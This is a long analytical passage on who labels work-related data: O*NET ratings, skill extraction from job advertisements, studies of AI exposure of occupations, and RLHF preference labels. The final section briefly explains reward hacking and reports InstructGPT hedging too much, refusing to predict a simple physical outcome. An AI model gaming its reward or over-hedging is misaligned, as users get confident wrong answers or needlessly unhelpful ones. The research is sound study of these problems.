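Handel reports that O\*NET scores generally correlate sensibly with wages. This is some evidence that the scores measure skill, since employers pay more for scarce skills. But analysts know roughly which occupations are well paid and respected, and would produce the same correlation if they rated prestige instead of skill. To rule that out, the ratings would have to distinguish between skills that well-paid jobs need in different amounts. Handel also found an average correlation of 0.92 between the importance and level scales, which are supposed to measure different things, so the second scale adds little information.

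The most demanding test is whether the requirements that raters call important distinguish good workers from poor ones. Weekley and colleagues ran a version of this test for personality traits. In 48 studies, a total of about 12,000 employees had filled in personality questionnaires and their supervisors had rated their performance, which showed how well each trait, such as dependability, predicted performance. Separately, 1,533 people who knew the jobs had rated how important each trait was. The researchers then calculated the correlation between a trait's rated importance and how well it predicted performance within each of four groups of jobs.

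The correlation was about 0.5 for retail staff and retail managers, and zero for sales professionals. For customer service staff, it was 0.56 in one of the paper's tables and 0.26 in another. The correlation averaged 0.38 over the four groups. The researchers also compared incumbents with supervisors.

| Jobs | Incumbents' ratings | Supervisors' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Sales professionals | 0.16 | 0.28 |
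| Customer service staff | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Retail staff | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Retail managers | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.29 | 0.43 |

Supervisors did better in three groups of jobs and worse in the fourth. Each correlation covers only 16 to 21 traits, so the individual figures are imprecise. The test may also favour supervisors, because they supplied the performance ratings. If they share a mistaken idea of what makes a good shop assistant, it will affect both their trait ratings and their performance ratings.

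Raters who said they knew the job extremely well had an average correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.22 for the others, while long experience in the job brought no reliable gain. These results and the benefit of training in Lievens and Sanchez's study suggest that O\*NET could train a few supervisors and workers who know each job very well and have them rate a sample of occupations as a check on the analysts. O\*NET does not use this option for skills.

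Weekley and colleagues' result shows that people can judge what a job requires with some accuracy, which earlier studies had mostly failed to find. But they did not test analysts, and their raters scored personality traits, not O\*NET's skills or abilities, so the result is not evidence that O\*NET's eight analysts can do the same. To check the analysts' ratings of deductive reasoning in a similar way, researchers would give the same reasoning test to workers in many occupations and see whether scores predict performance best where the analysts rated reasoning as most important. Even correct ratings might do poorly on this check, because differences between occupations may be hard to detect. In the military studies that Weekley and colleagues review, general combinations of mental tests usually predicted performance about as well as combinations designed for a particular job.

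## What do models trained on labelled job advertisements find?

Employers publish millions of job advertisements, which are more specific and more recent than O\*NET's ratings of whole occupations. Unlike the ratings, advertisements can show what one hospital wants from its next nurse, or whether employers began asking for a new programming language this year. Skill extraction means using software to find the skills in such texts. Employment agencies use the results to compile statistics on the demand for skills, and recruitment firms use them to match applicants with vacancies.

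A model trained on labelled job advertisements finds phrases like the ones its annotators marked. The correct interpretation of those phrases depends on which of three constructs the annotators were labelling.

- The words in the advertisement: does the text mention working with others? Any careful reader can check.
- What the employer wants: would the manager turn down an applicant who works badly with others? The advertisement is evidence of this, but a recruiter may have copied half of it from an old one.
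- What the work needs: could somebody do the job well without working with others? The employer can be wrong about this, for instance by demanding a degree that its best workers lack.

The skills listed in a job advertisement often differ from those the job requires. *A Human Perspective to AI-based Candidate Screening* (Vásquez-Rodríguez, Audrin and colleagues, 2024) points out that many companies publish generic advertisements and leave required skills unstated. The teamwork project has this problem too.

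### ESCO and the meaning of "skill"

Many projects base their definition of a skill on ESCO (European Skills, Competences, Qualifications and Occupations). The European Commission began developing ESCO in 2010 because each member state had its own classification, according to Dublin Core, a metadata standards organisation. ESCO now lists nearly 14,000 skills, including the programming language Haskell and "disarm land mine".

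ESCO defines knowledge as the facts, principles, theories and practices that a person has learned about a field, and skill as the ability to apply knowledge to complete tasks and solve problems. In an example from *SKILLSPAN* (Zhang, Jensen and colleagues, 2022), the programming language Python is knowledge, and applying it to a task is a skill. A UK Government evaluation found some ESCO entries "not distinct enough", which makes it harder to compare jobs.

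Researchers who use ESCO still disagree about what counts as a skill. Senger, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Computational Job Market Analysis*, reviewed 26 publications on skill extraction. Two teams used the same version of ESCO, but one merged hard and soft skills and the other kept them apart. Some researchers treated knowledge as part of a hard skill. Others did not define a skill and left the decision to the labellers. Senger and colleagues name three of these studies that do not identify the labellers.

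### Who labelled SkillSpan?

The labels in SkillSpan, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues built, depend on the judgment of a few people. Annotators marked about 12,600 spans (stretches of consecutive words) as skill or knowledge in 391 English-language job advertisements. Zhang and colleagues call these annotators "domain experts" in the abstract, but in an appendix they describe three hired students aged 25 to 30. One was a professional annotator with a background in linguistics, and the other two had backgrounds in computer science.

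The computer scientists could reasonably count as experts on the 142 advertisements from Stack Overflow, a website for programmers. The other 249 came from a general job site and a government agency and covered many kinds of work. The appendix does not mention any experience of recruitment or job analysis.

Senger and colleagues, two of whom had worked on SkillSpan, later repeated the description of the dataset as labelled by experts. Vásquez-Rodríguez and colleagues appear to cite it as an example of work with annotators from human resources, which is even further from what the appendix describes.

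Zhang and colleagues labelled the advertisements carefully. They drafted guidelines from a few advertisements and revised them after each of three short trial rounds. All three annotators then labelled 90 more advertisements and redid the first 11. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) rose from about 0.6 in the early rounds to between 0.70 and 0.75. The linguist then labelled the remaining 290 alone.

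The researchers used 200 of those 290 to train their models, so one person supplied every training label. They used the other 90 to compare models during development. For the final test, they used the 101 advertisements that all three people had labelled, and took the majority answer as the label for each.

This division allows a rough check on whether the models learned the linguist's personal habits. If they did, they should score higher on the 90 advertisements that she labelled alone than on those labelled by majority vote. The best model for skills did, with F1 scores of 60.1 and 56.6, but the best model for knowledge scored lower on hers, with 60.7 and 63.9. The evidence is weak, because the two sets contain different advertisements and the linguist also had a vote in the majority labels, but it gives no sign of a large effect in one direction. The check also cannot detect habits that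 all three annotators acquired from following the same guidelines.

A linguist may have been a good choice to label the words in an advertisement, because much of the task is deciding where a phrase begins and ends, under rules such as starting a skill at its verb if it has one. She had less basis for judging which skills an employer would insist on or which a job needs.

### What the rules teach a model

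Zhang and colleagues published their guidelines, which none of the 14 earlier studies they reviewed had done. Readers can therefore see what a model trained on SkillSpan cannot learn.

| Rule | Example | What the labels lose |
|---|---|---|
| Tag "good-to-haves" in the same way as requirements | Python gets the same tag if it is optional | Whether a skill is essential |
| Tag what the employee will learn in the job | Skills listed after "after this x months of training" | Whether the applicant needs it on the first day |
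| Leave out the level | Only "English" gets a tag in "You master English on level C1" | How good the applicant has to be |
| Leave job titles untagged | "Experienced Java Engineer" gets no tag | Java, if the text mentions it nowhere else |

These rules are sensible for recording which skills a text mentions, but they can mislead someone who wants to know which skills employers require. Suppose 100 advertisements mention Python, 60 as a requirement and 40 as a bonus. A model that had learned the rules perfectly would find Python in all 100, and an economist who took 100 as the number of jobs requiring Python would overstate the true number by two-thirds.

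Annotators also had to mark a phrase as a skill whenever they were in doubt. The guidelines don't specify whether this means doubt between skill and knowledge, or between skill and nothing. If it means the latter, the rule would hide uncertainty. Suppose 100 advertisements contain "passionate about data", and annotators without the rule would tag it as a skill half the time. A classifier trained on their labels would give the phrase a probability of about 0.5. If everyone follows the rule, all 100 get the tag, and the probability rises towards 1. Annotator agreement and model confidence both increase without any new evidence about whether the phrase describes a skill. Conventions like this may explain part of the rise in agreement.

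Some labels don't fit ESCO's definitions. "Right to work in the uk" was among the most common "knowledge" spans from the general job site, although it is a legal status and not something a person learns. "Project management" was among both the five most common skills and the five most common kinds of knowledge in the government agency's advertisements.

### One sentence, three sets of labels

Other projects would label the same text differently. Consider this sentence: "Join our friendly team: you enjoy working in a team, and knowledge of SQL is a plus." (SQL is a language for querying databases.)

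| Scheme | Question | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| SkillSpan | Which words name a skill or knowledge? | "working in a team" is a skill; "SQL" is knowledge |
| Soft-skill matching | Does this phrase from a list describe the candidate? | "friendly": no; "working in a team": yes, if it is on the list; nobody asks about SQL |
| Judging ESCO skills | Does the advertisement require this skill? | SQL: yes; probably also "database", "use databases" and "use query languages" |

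All three sets of labels are correct under their own rules. None records that SQL is optional or whether the work needs a team.

### Crowdworkers and specialists

The soft-skill scheme comes from Sayfullina, Malmi and Kannala's *Learning Representations for Soft Skill Matching* (2018). They searched British advertisements for phrases from a list of 1,072 soft skills, showed each phrase to at least three crowdworkers with up to ten words on either side, and asked whether it described the candidate. Fluent readers can answer this without knowing the job, so the question suited non-experts. Whoever wrote the list had already made the harder decision about what counts as a soft skill.

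Workers answered "no" for only 427 of the roughly 4,400 labelled phrases, too few to train a balanced model. Sayfullina and colleagues therefore picked the nine phrases that workers had rejected more than 70% of the time. They labelled 15,000 more snippets containing these phrases as "no", after discarding any with a word such as "candidate" nearby. Nearly 99% of the "no" labels in the training data came from this rule, so a model could get most of them right by memorising nine phrases.

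The researchers tested their models on labels from people, which was fairer. A program that accepted every phrase on the list would have had a precision of 89.5%. The best model reached 95% precision, but it missed 16% of the phrases that described the candidate.

For *Development of a Benchmark Corpus to Support Entity Recognition in Job Descriptions*, Green, Maynard and Lin (2022) gave crowdworkers the harder task of marking skills, qualifications, experience, occupations and industries in 10,000 sentences. The researchers had planned to separate hard from soft skills. In trials, 40% of annotators classed "familiarity with European Standards" as a soft skill, and 40% classed "maintaining high levels of accuracy" as a hard one, so the researchers merged the two categories.

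Green and colleagues also screened workers strictly. Of the 178 people who tried the qualification task, 39 passed by labelling enough words and matching the answer key on more than 70% of them. The researchers based the 70% threshold partly on an experiment with a standard dataset of labelled names. Models trained on deliberately corrupted labels did poorly once workers' accuracy fell below about 40%, especially when the errors were systematic.

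Even the workers who passed tended to mark a whole list as one item, such as "Asbestos Surveyors, Lead Asbestos Surveyors, Asbestos Analysts". Green and colleagues split these lists at the commas before training, but their model still merged separate skills, including "communication" and "influencing". They attribute this to the model's inability to detect where a skill ends. The workers' labelling probably contributed too, because splitting at commas doesn't separate skills joined by "and".

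The model's F1 score was 0.59, almost the same as the best combined score on SkillSpan (0.60). The first score measures agreement with labels by the person who wrote Green and colleagues' definitions, and the second measures agreement with the majority of SkillSpan's three annotators, so the similar scores do not mean that the two models are equally good at finding skills.

Few projects have used annotators trained in job analysis. For *Skill Extraction from Resumes and Job Offers across Six Languages*, Vásquez-Rodríguez, Audrin and colleagues had four annotators, including human-resources researchers and specialists, label 600 advertisements and 600 CVs. The guidelines drew on the job-analysis literature, and the annotators met to practise and settle unclear cases. They therefore probably had more construct knowledge than SkillSpan's annotators.

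A small language model trained on such labels had an F1 score of only 0.22 for hard skills in English advertisements, or 0.41 when partly overlapping phrases counted as matches. A program that looked up ESCO terms in the text scored 0.05 and 0.23 on the same two measures. The team chose a model that could run cheaply on a company's own computers, so stronger models might do much better.

Three evaluators then examined sentences on which the model and the annotators differed. In the French advertisements, 64% of the items they classified were career-related terms that did not meet the definition of a skill. The evaluators attributed 7% to 18% of the items, depending on the language, to mistakes by the annotators. Nobody without the annotators' training labelled the same documents, so the study cannot show how much that training helped.

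### Employers' own tags

*Retrieving Skills from Job Descriptions* (Bhola, Halder and colleagues, 2020) uses 20,298 advertisements from a Singapore government website where employers choose skill tags from a list. The tags often disagreed with the text, although the people who post an advertisement might be expected to know best what the employer wants. In 40% of advertisements, the tags left out at least a fifth of the skills that the text stated explicitly. A typical skill was also missing from the text in 86% of the advertisements tagged with it.

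One employer wanted a developer for supply-chain software who knew several Java technologies and was familiar with Docker, a tool for packaging programs. The tags included Java but not Docker. They also included C#, C++ and ASP.NET, which do not appear in the published extract.

Bhola and colleagues suspect poor communication between recruiters, who may know little about the field, and the employer's own experts. If they are right, this is another case of the wrong person choosing the labels. The website's form may also have encouraged employers to pick 20 tags, since they chose an average of 19.98 per advertisement.

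Bhola and colleagues' best model recovered 80% of an advertisement's tags in its first 30 suggestions. They did not count its other suggestions as mistakes, because a job might need a skill that its advertisement wasn't tagged with. This was reasonable, but it means that a model can score well by copying employers' habits, for example by adding C# to every programming job if they do.

### Does the advertisement require the skill?

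The cheapest way to label job advertisements is to have a program search them for ESCO's own terms. In *Design of Negative Sampling Strategies for Distantly Supervised Skill Extraction*, Decorte, Van Hautte and colleagues (2022) checked this method against labels they had assigned by hand to part of SkillSpan. Its precision was 79%, but its recall was only 14.6%, because employers rarely use ESCO's wording. For example, the search misses "partner continuously with your many stakeholders", which corresponds to ESCO's "communicate with stakeholders".

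The hand labels also showed that only 64.5% of the spans SkillSpan's annotators had marked matched an ESCO skill. The rest had no suitable entry in ESCO or were too vague, such as "apply your expertise".

In *Evaluating ESCO skill classifiers* (Marconi, Baer and colleagues, 2025), experts judged whether an advertisement required a given ESCO skill, a question closer to what employers want. They accepted skills that the text named, even as "a plus", and skills that a task in the text necessarily implied. They did not use their own knowledge of the job to fill gaps. For example, some advertisements in Luxembourg consist of little more than "maçon polyvalent", meaning a builder who can do several kinds of work. Under the rules, these advertisements require no skills, though the researchers acknowledge that the job evidently requires some.

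The team first used 102 advertisements for IT jobs to test a keyword program that Luxembourg's public employment service uses. For the 102 skills it found most often, its accuracy averaged 87.3%. High accuracy was easy to reach because most skills are absent from most advertisements. Across the whole evaluation, more than 80% of the correct answers were "no", so a program that never found anything would have been right that often. The program's average recall was 32.2%. It found nearly every requirement for Python or SQL, but usually less than 10% of those for general skills such as "use IT tools".

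Three of the researchers then judged which of 115 skills appeared in each of 35 advertisements for IT and finance jobs, and compared the keyword program and GPT-4o, a large language model, against their majority answer. The keyword program had significantly higher accuracy and recall for the skills that either program found most often, but the two programs did not differ significantly for less common skills.

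This result is weak evidence about language models in general. Two of the researchers had repeatedly corrected the keyword program's search terms for the 100 most common skills, but no one made similar corrections for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is also several generations old. One of the 20 skills it found most often was "engage in citizenship through digital technologies", which employers rarely ask for. A current model might avoid such mistakes.

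A third program, which compared the meanings of sentences and skills, gave different results again. Its 20 most frequent skills included none of the keyword program's top 20. A ministry that planned training courses around the most common skills would get a different list from each program.

The researchers also estimated that the average advertisement in their sample required 262 ESCO skills. The other datasets contain far fewer labels per advertisement.

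| Labels | Who supplied them | Average per advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Tags on the Singapore website | Whoever posted the advertisement | 20 |
| SkillSpan's spans | One linguist for most, three people for the rest | 32 |
| ESCO skills in Luxembourg | Three researchers | 262 |

Most of the gap probably comes from the question, although the advertisements also differ. Someone who needs SQL also needs "database" and "use databases", and ESCO counts each separately.

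The figure of 262 is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 to 517. The researchers sampled 50 of the 13,290 skills that neither program had found, so each sampled skill represented about 266. The experts judged that an advertisement required one of these skills in about 25 of 1,750 cases (1.4%). Those 25 judgments account for roughly 186 of the 262 skills (13,290 × 0.014), so a few different answers would have changed the total considerably.

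Newer projects use language models more widely. *SkiLLens* (De Santo, Malandri and colleagues, 2026) uses them to recognise new skills in millions of European advertisements and link those skills to standard terms. This helps with skills that appear faster than ESCO's editors can add them. But *Enhancing Job Matching* (2025) reports a shortage of labelled data and had to introduce three new datasets to test its methods. It also notes that the developers of SkillGPT, an earlier system that matched summaries of advertisements to ESCO, published no detailed evaluation. A stronger model will probably find more of the skills that an advertisement implies, but its developers still have to decide whether a skill described as "a plus" counts as a requirement.

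### From the advertisement to the work

None of these labels came from people who had done the advertised jobs or watched anyone else do them. This matters most for claims about change over time. Suppose the share of nursing advertisements that mention teamwork rises from 30% to 45% in ten years. Hospital work may have changed, or recruiters may have started to state a requirement that every nurse already knew about. Even if a model identified the words perfectly, its results would show the same increase in both cases.

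The research group could test this on a few hundred new advertisements by asking the hiring managers which skills would decide an application, and later asking the people they hired how far their main tasks depend on colleagues. If the labels predicted the managers' answers but not the workers', the group could use its model to study what employers look for, but not to count the jobs that require teamwork. If the same advertisement often led to jobs with very different amounts of teamwork, better annotators would not help, because the text would not show how much teamwork a job requires.

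## Who judges which work AI can do?

Job advertisements describe the work employers want done, but not how much of it a machine could do. To estimate that, researchers usually take O\*NET's descriptions of occupations, have somebody judge whether AI could do the work, and add up the answers. The labellers have mostly been machine-learning researchers, online workers, people who review chatbots' answers, and language models, with little input from people who do the jobs.

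### Seventy labels for 702 occupations

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated that 47% of American employment is at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne reached this widely cited estimate in five steps, starting from 70 yes-or-no labels.

1. They used the technical literature and a workshop at Oxford University's engineering department to identify three things that machines did badly: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative work and social interaction.
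2. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read O\*NET's descriptions and labelled 70 occupations 1 (automatable) or 0 (not). An occupation got a 1 only if they thought that state-of-the-art equipment, with enough data, could do all its tasks. They labelled only the occupations they felt surest about.
3. They chose nine O\*NET ratings to represent the three obstacles, including manual dexterity, originality and persuasion.
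4. They trained a classifier to predict the labels from the nine ratings, and used it to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation.
5. They added up employment in the occupations with a probability above 0.7.

The labellers were experts on the technology but knew most of the work only from written descriptions. The paper reports no measure of agreement between them.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, using 100 random divisions. The average AUC was 0.894, so the classifier ranked an occupation labelled automatable above one labelled safe about 89% of the time. As with the "team player" labels, this shows only that the labels follow a pattern. A high score was also likely, because the same workshop had informed both the labels and the choice of ratings. The test covered only clear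 cases, because the doubtful ones were all among the 632 unlabelled occupations.

Frey and Osborne argued that labelling only the clear cases reduced the risk of subjective bias. American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* objects that this selects the jobs on which the labellers agree, and they may all be wrong in the same way. The classifier also contradicted some of their labels. For example, they had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, but it gave that job a 94% chance of automation. Frey and Osborne expected the classifier to correct mistaken labels, but nobody could check whether it had because, as they acknowledge, the true answer is known only once a machine has taken over the occupation.

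The 47% is an estimate of the share of jobs that technology might be able to do over an unspecified period, "perhaps a decade or two". It leaves out wages, regulation and public resistance, so it is not a forecast of how many jobs would disappear.

### Crowdworkers with an expert rubric

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn, and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, studied smaller units of work, using 2,069 work activities from O\*NET. Workers on the crowdwork platform CrowdFlower rated each activity against 23 statements, on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". One criterion was whether a task's actions and results can be measured well enough for a machine to learn the connection between them. The average rating was the activity's "suitability for machine learning".

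The technical knowledge came from the rubric. According to *How will machine learning transform labor market*, its criteria came from interviews with leading machine-learning experts. Nothing in the published account suggests that the crowdworkers had done the work they rated. *Using Big Data to Understand the Workforce*, a set of slides from the project, states that ten people scored each activity, but the main paper does not report how closely they agreed.

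Agreement matters here because the occupations' scores were so close together. On the five-point scale, massage therapists scored lowest (2.78) and concierges and mechanical drafters highest (3.90), but half of all occupations fell between 3.40 and 3.50. An error of a tenth of a point could move an occupation from the bottom quarter to the top quarter.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues' main conclusion, which depends less on the exact ranking, was that most occupations contain some tasks that suit machine learning but few, if any, contain only such tasks. They therefore expected firms to redesign jobs more often than eliminate them. They also warned that the rubric covers only technical feasibility in the near term and that researchers would have to update it as the technology changed.

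### Annotators who knew chatbots

Large language models soon made an update necessary. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, which appeared in its final form in 2024, asked whether a model could at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. Annotators chose among three main categories:

- E0, no exposure: the model saves less time than that, or makes the work worse.
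- E1, direct exposure: a chatbot alone can halve the time.
- E2, exposure with software: a chatbot alone cannot, but software built on one could.

An occupation's usual score, β, is the share of its tasks in E1 plus half the share in E2. The researchers, most of whom worked at OpenAI, labelled the clearly physical activities. Contractors who had reviewed OpenAI models' answers labelled the rest. An early version of GPT-4 separately labelled all 19,265 tasks in O\*NET.

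These annotators knew what language models could do, but Eloundou and colleagues describe them as "not occupationally diverse" and concede that good labels would require people who do the jobs or know them in depth. Most annotators did not know which occupation an activity belonged to. O\*NET lists "Execute sales or other financial transactions" for both online merchants, who can do it entirely by computer, and casino cashiers, who hand over money.

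For 80.8% of tasks, GPT-4 and the human annotators agreed on whether a chatbot alone was enough. But each put only about 15% of tasks in the chatbot-alone category, so they would have agreed on about 75% by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.23. Agreement beyond chance was much higher on whether a task had any exposure, with or without extra software (82.1%, or a kappa of about 0.65). Even there, GPT-4's labels were not fully independent of the human ones, because the researchers had adjusted its instructions to match a sample of human labels.

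Some conclusions differed greatly depending on which labels were used. When both kinds of exposure were counted, 15 occupations were "fully exposed" according to the human labels and 86 according to GPT-4's. The main result was that 19% of workers are in occupations with at least half their tasks exposed. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when or whether employers would adopt the technology and wrote that none of their sets of labels was the definitive truth.

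### How far the measures agree

Frey and Osborne illustrated their theory with dishwashers, whose work they expected to be easier to automate than that of public relations specialists because it needs little social intelligence. Ten years later, Eloundou and colleagues' human annotators put public relations specialists among the five most exposed occupations. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025, last revised November 2026), Dominski, Boes and Lee had language models rate what AI could do before chatbots and after AI agents arrived. The rating for dishwashers had the second-smallest increase of any occupation.

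This reversal is partly due to the studies asking different questions. Frey and Osborne included robots and asked about whole jobs, whereas Eloundou and colleagues asked about language software and time saved. But the technology also developed in a way the experts of 2013 had not expected, since they thought highly creative jobs would be safe for decades.

The choice of measure also changes which workers appear to be at risk. Frey and Osborne's probabilities fall steeply as wages rise, Brynjolfsson and colleagues' scores barely change (a correlation of −0.14), and Eloundou and colleagues' scores rise. *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), a brief from the ILO, the United Nations' labour agency, describes the same shift, with older measures highlighting routine, lower-paid jobs and newer ones highlighting analytical and managerial jobs. A government that used Frey and Osborne's 2013 figures to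 direct retraining would have helped different people from one that used Eloundou and colleagues' 2023 figures.

Recent measures sometimes agree closely. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports a high correlation with Eloundou and colleagues' scores despite using completely different prompts, and treats this as validation of AI labelling. But both methods use language models to judge written descriptions of work. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, agreement between such similar methods is closer to reliability than to validity.

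AI models do not always agree in their ratings. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes how Yin and colleagues gave several models the same rubric and task descriptions. The share of the average job's tasks rated as exposed to AI ranged from 14% to 51% depending on the model, and the models' rankings of occupations barely correlated. Dominski and colleagues' three models also differed in how high their ratings were overall, but their occupation scores correlated at above 0.9. Those models rated small pieces of tasks against a fixed description of AI's abilities, which may have left less room for interpretation.

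Even one set of labels can support very different headlines. E2 gets half weight because somebody still has to build the software. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) changed only that weight and recalculated how many American workers are in occupations that score above 0.5.

| Weight given to E2 | Workers in exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million |
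| 0.5 (the usual choice) | 36.2 million |
| 0.75 | 61.5 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million |

Better annotators could not settle which row is right, because the weight expresses how much a possibility should count today. Anyone who publishes such a total should report it for several weights.

### Did the labels predict anything?

The 2023 labels predicted fairly well which occupations would use AI. Dominski and colleagues compared several measures with a survey of American workers from August 2025 to May 2026. In the 141 occupations with enough respondents, the share who used generative AI at work ranged from 5% to 87%. This share had a correlation of 0.73 with Eloundou and colleagues' broadest measure, which counts E2 in full, and 0.70 with an index by Felten and colleagues that links AI's abilities to those each occupation needs. Some occupations had as few as 20 respondents, and the resulting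 noise probably lowers both correlations.

Dominski and colleagues' own ratings of what AI before chatbots could do had a correlation of −0.01 with this use. A label about one generation of technology may therefore be useless for the next, even if it was correct.

A high correlation across all occupations can come largely from separating desk jobs from manual ones, which takes little expertise. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) therefore compares workers within the same broad occupational class, and still finds that exposure predicts reported AI use. Distinguishing between tasks is harder. Mouchel and colleagues tested GPT-4's 2023 labels against records of which tasks people bring to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The labels had an AUC of 0.766 across all tasks, but only 0.543 among the tasks labeled as exposed, where random guessing would score 0.5. This is partly because the labels have only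 two levels for those tasks. A group of seven newer models, whose averaged ratings distinguish more levels, scored between 0.64 and 0.67.

Even the 0.766 makes the old labels look better than they are. Anthropic's measure counts a task as used only if Eloundou and colleagues had already labeled it as exposed, so use of Claude for a task labeled E0 could never count against the labels. The same filter affects the 0.64 correlation between occupations' scores and their use of Claude. The survey of workers is better evidence because it did not depend on the labels.

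Employment is a weaker test of these labels, because a firm whose tools halve the time a task takes might hire fewer people, or might sell more and hire the same number. Dominski and colleagues found that between the first halves of 2023 and 2026, total employment did not fall significantly more in occupations whose exposure had risen more. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of the increase in exposure. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job. Most of that decline came from office and customer service work, not programming. Unemployment among these young workers did not rise, so employers probably hired fewer of them instead of dismissing them.

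Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline. The decline shrank by up to half when they adjusted for how much of each occupation's work people do remotely. Other researchers date the decline to before ChatGPT or find little effect in Nordic records. These results also use new ratings of how AI's abilities changed, so they are not a direct test of the 2018 or 2023 labels.

### Professionals who test the models

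Researchers can give AI the work and have professionals judge the result, instead of asking people to guess what AI can do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI project, did this for 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. The professionals needed at least four years' experience in their occupation, and those hired had an average of 14. Applicants also had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than 10% got to contribute tasks.

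The professionals wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, each with a request, usually some files, and a finished product such as a report or spreadsheet. Each task would take an expert about seven hours on average, and at least three people reviewed it. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared models' work with the human expert's, without labels showing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. But the graders could sometimes guess the source, because the models had recognisable styles and Grok's output occasionally included its name.

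These judges therefore had the subject knowledge that earlier labellers lacked, but they still often disagreed. Two graders judging the same work agreed 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win or loss as half an agreement. Random answers would score at least 50%. A model's overall score is steadier because it averages nine comparisons for each of the 220 tasks.

When *GDPVAL* launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6% of comparisons. By December 2025, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% (Arora, 2025). GPT-5.2 is now several generations old, so current models would probably do better. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra needed 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

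A win rate of 70.9% does not mean that AI can do 70.9% of a job. It does not even show that a worker would save half the time, which was Eloundou and colleagues' test. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that an expert took 404 minutes to do an average task and 109 minutes to check a model's attempt. Suppose the expert uses the model's work if it beats a human's and otherwise does the whole task herself. GPT-5 won outright 39% of the time and took about 4 minutes, so the expected time is

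4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

This is only 11% less than 404. With the same checking time, a model would have to win about 78% of the time to halve the total. The calculation somewhat understates the model's usefulness, because many of the losing answers were good enough to use, but it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes. Other professionals rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing answers as catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis.

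The choice of tasks also favours the models. GDPval covers occupations with mostly digital work, and GPT-4o decided which tasks counted as digital. The tasks exclude physical work, communication with other people, proprietary software and anything that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. Each request also explains what the worker needs to know, whereas in real work, finding out what a client wants may be most of the job. GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data.

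The 220 tasks involve only 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O\*NET lists for these occupations. Other tests do not fill the gap. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* examined 29 tests of AI on realistic work and estimated that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. Mercor calls its result provisional and left out tests that models have already mastered. It also sells the expert labour that new tests would need. Still, the omissions are easy to see in law, where models can be tested on drafting a contract, but lawyers also present evidence in court and supervise assistants.

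Researchers could combine the two approaches by having lawyers, nurses and scaffolders review every task in their own jobs, including those that can't be turned into a test, and then testing AI on a random sample of the tasks it could attempt. The workers would first need to see what current models can do, because a nurse knows which parts of her shift involve judgment but not necessarily which of those parts software can now handle.

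## What do chatbots learn from annotators who cannot check the answers?

Early chatbots learned from preference labels, each recording which of two answers an annotator judged better. These comparisons were much quicker than GDPval's, and the annotators often couldn't check the answers.

### From comparisons to a chatbot

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in three steps.

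1. Annotators wrote good answers to about 13,000 requests, and the researchers trained an existing language model, GPT-3, to imitate them.
2. For about 33,000 requests, annotators ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single number.
3. The chatbot answered about 31,000 requests and the reward model scored its answers. A training program then adjusted the chatbot so that high-scoring answers became more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model of step 1.

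The whole procedure is known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Step 2 depends on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two rewards into the chance that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the rewards are equal, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these predictions fit the labels as well as possible. If 73 out of 100 annotators prefer A, A's reward ends up higher by about 1.

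The reward therefore measures how often annotators choose an answer, whatever their reasons. If 95% of them prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the wrong answer gets a reward about 3 points higher (the natural logarithm of 95/5). This is the systematic error b(x) again, but step 3 makes it more harmful. A classifier trained on biased labels only repeats the bias, whereas a chatbot's training also searches for new text that scores well because of it. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

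### Who decided what "helpful" meant?

OpenAI's researchers themselves decided much of what their chatbots learned from annotators. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, wrote detailed instructions for them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. Chance agreement would be 50%, so this is a kappa of roughly 0.45. Most comparisons had only one labeller, so most disagreements went unrecorded.

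Contractors were instructed to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

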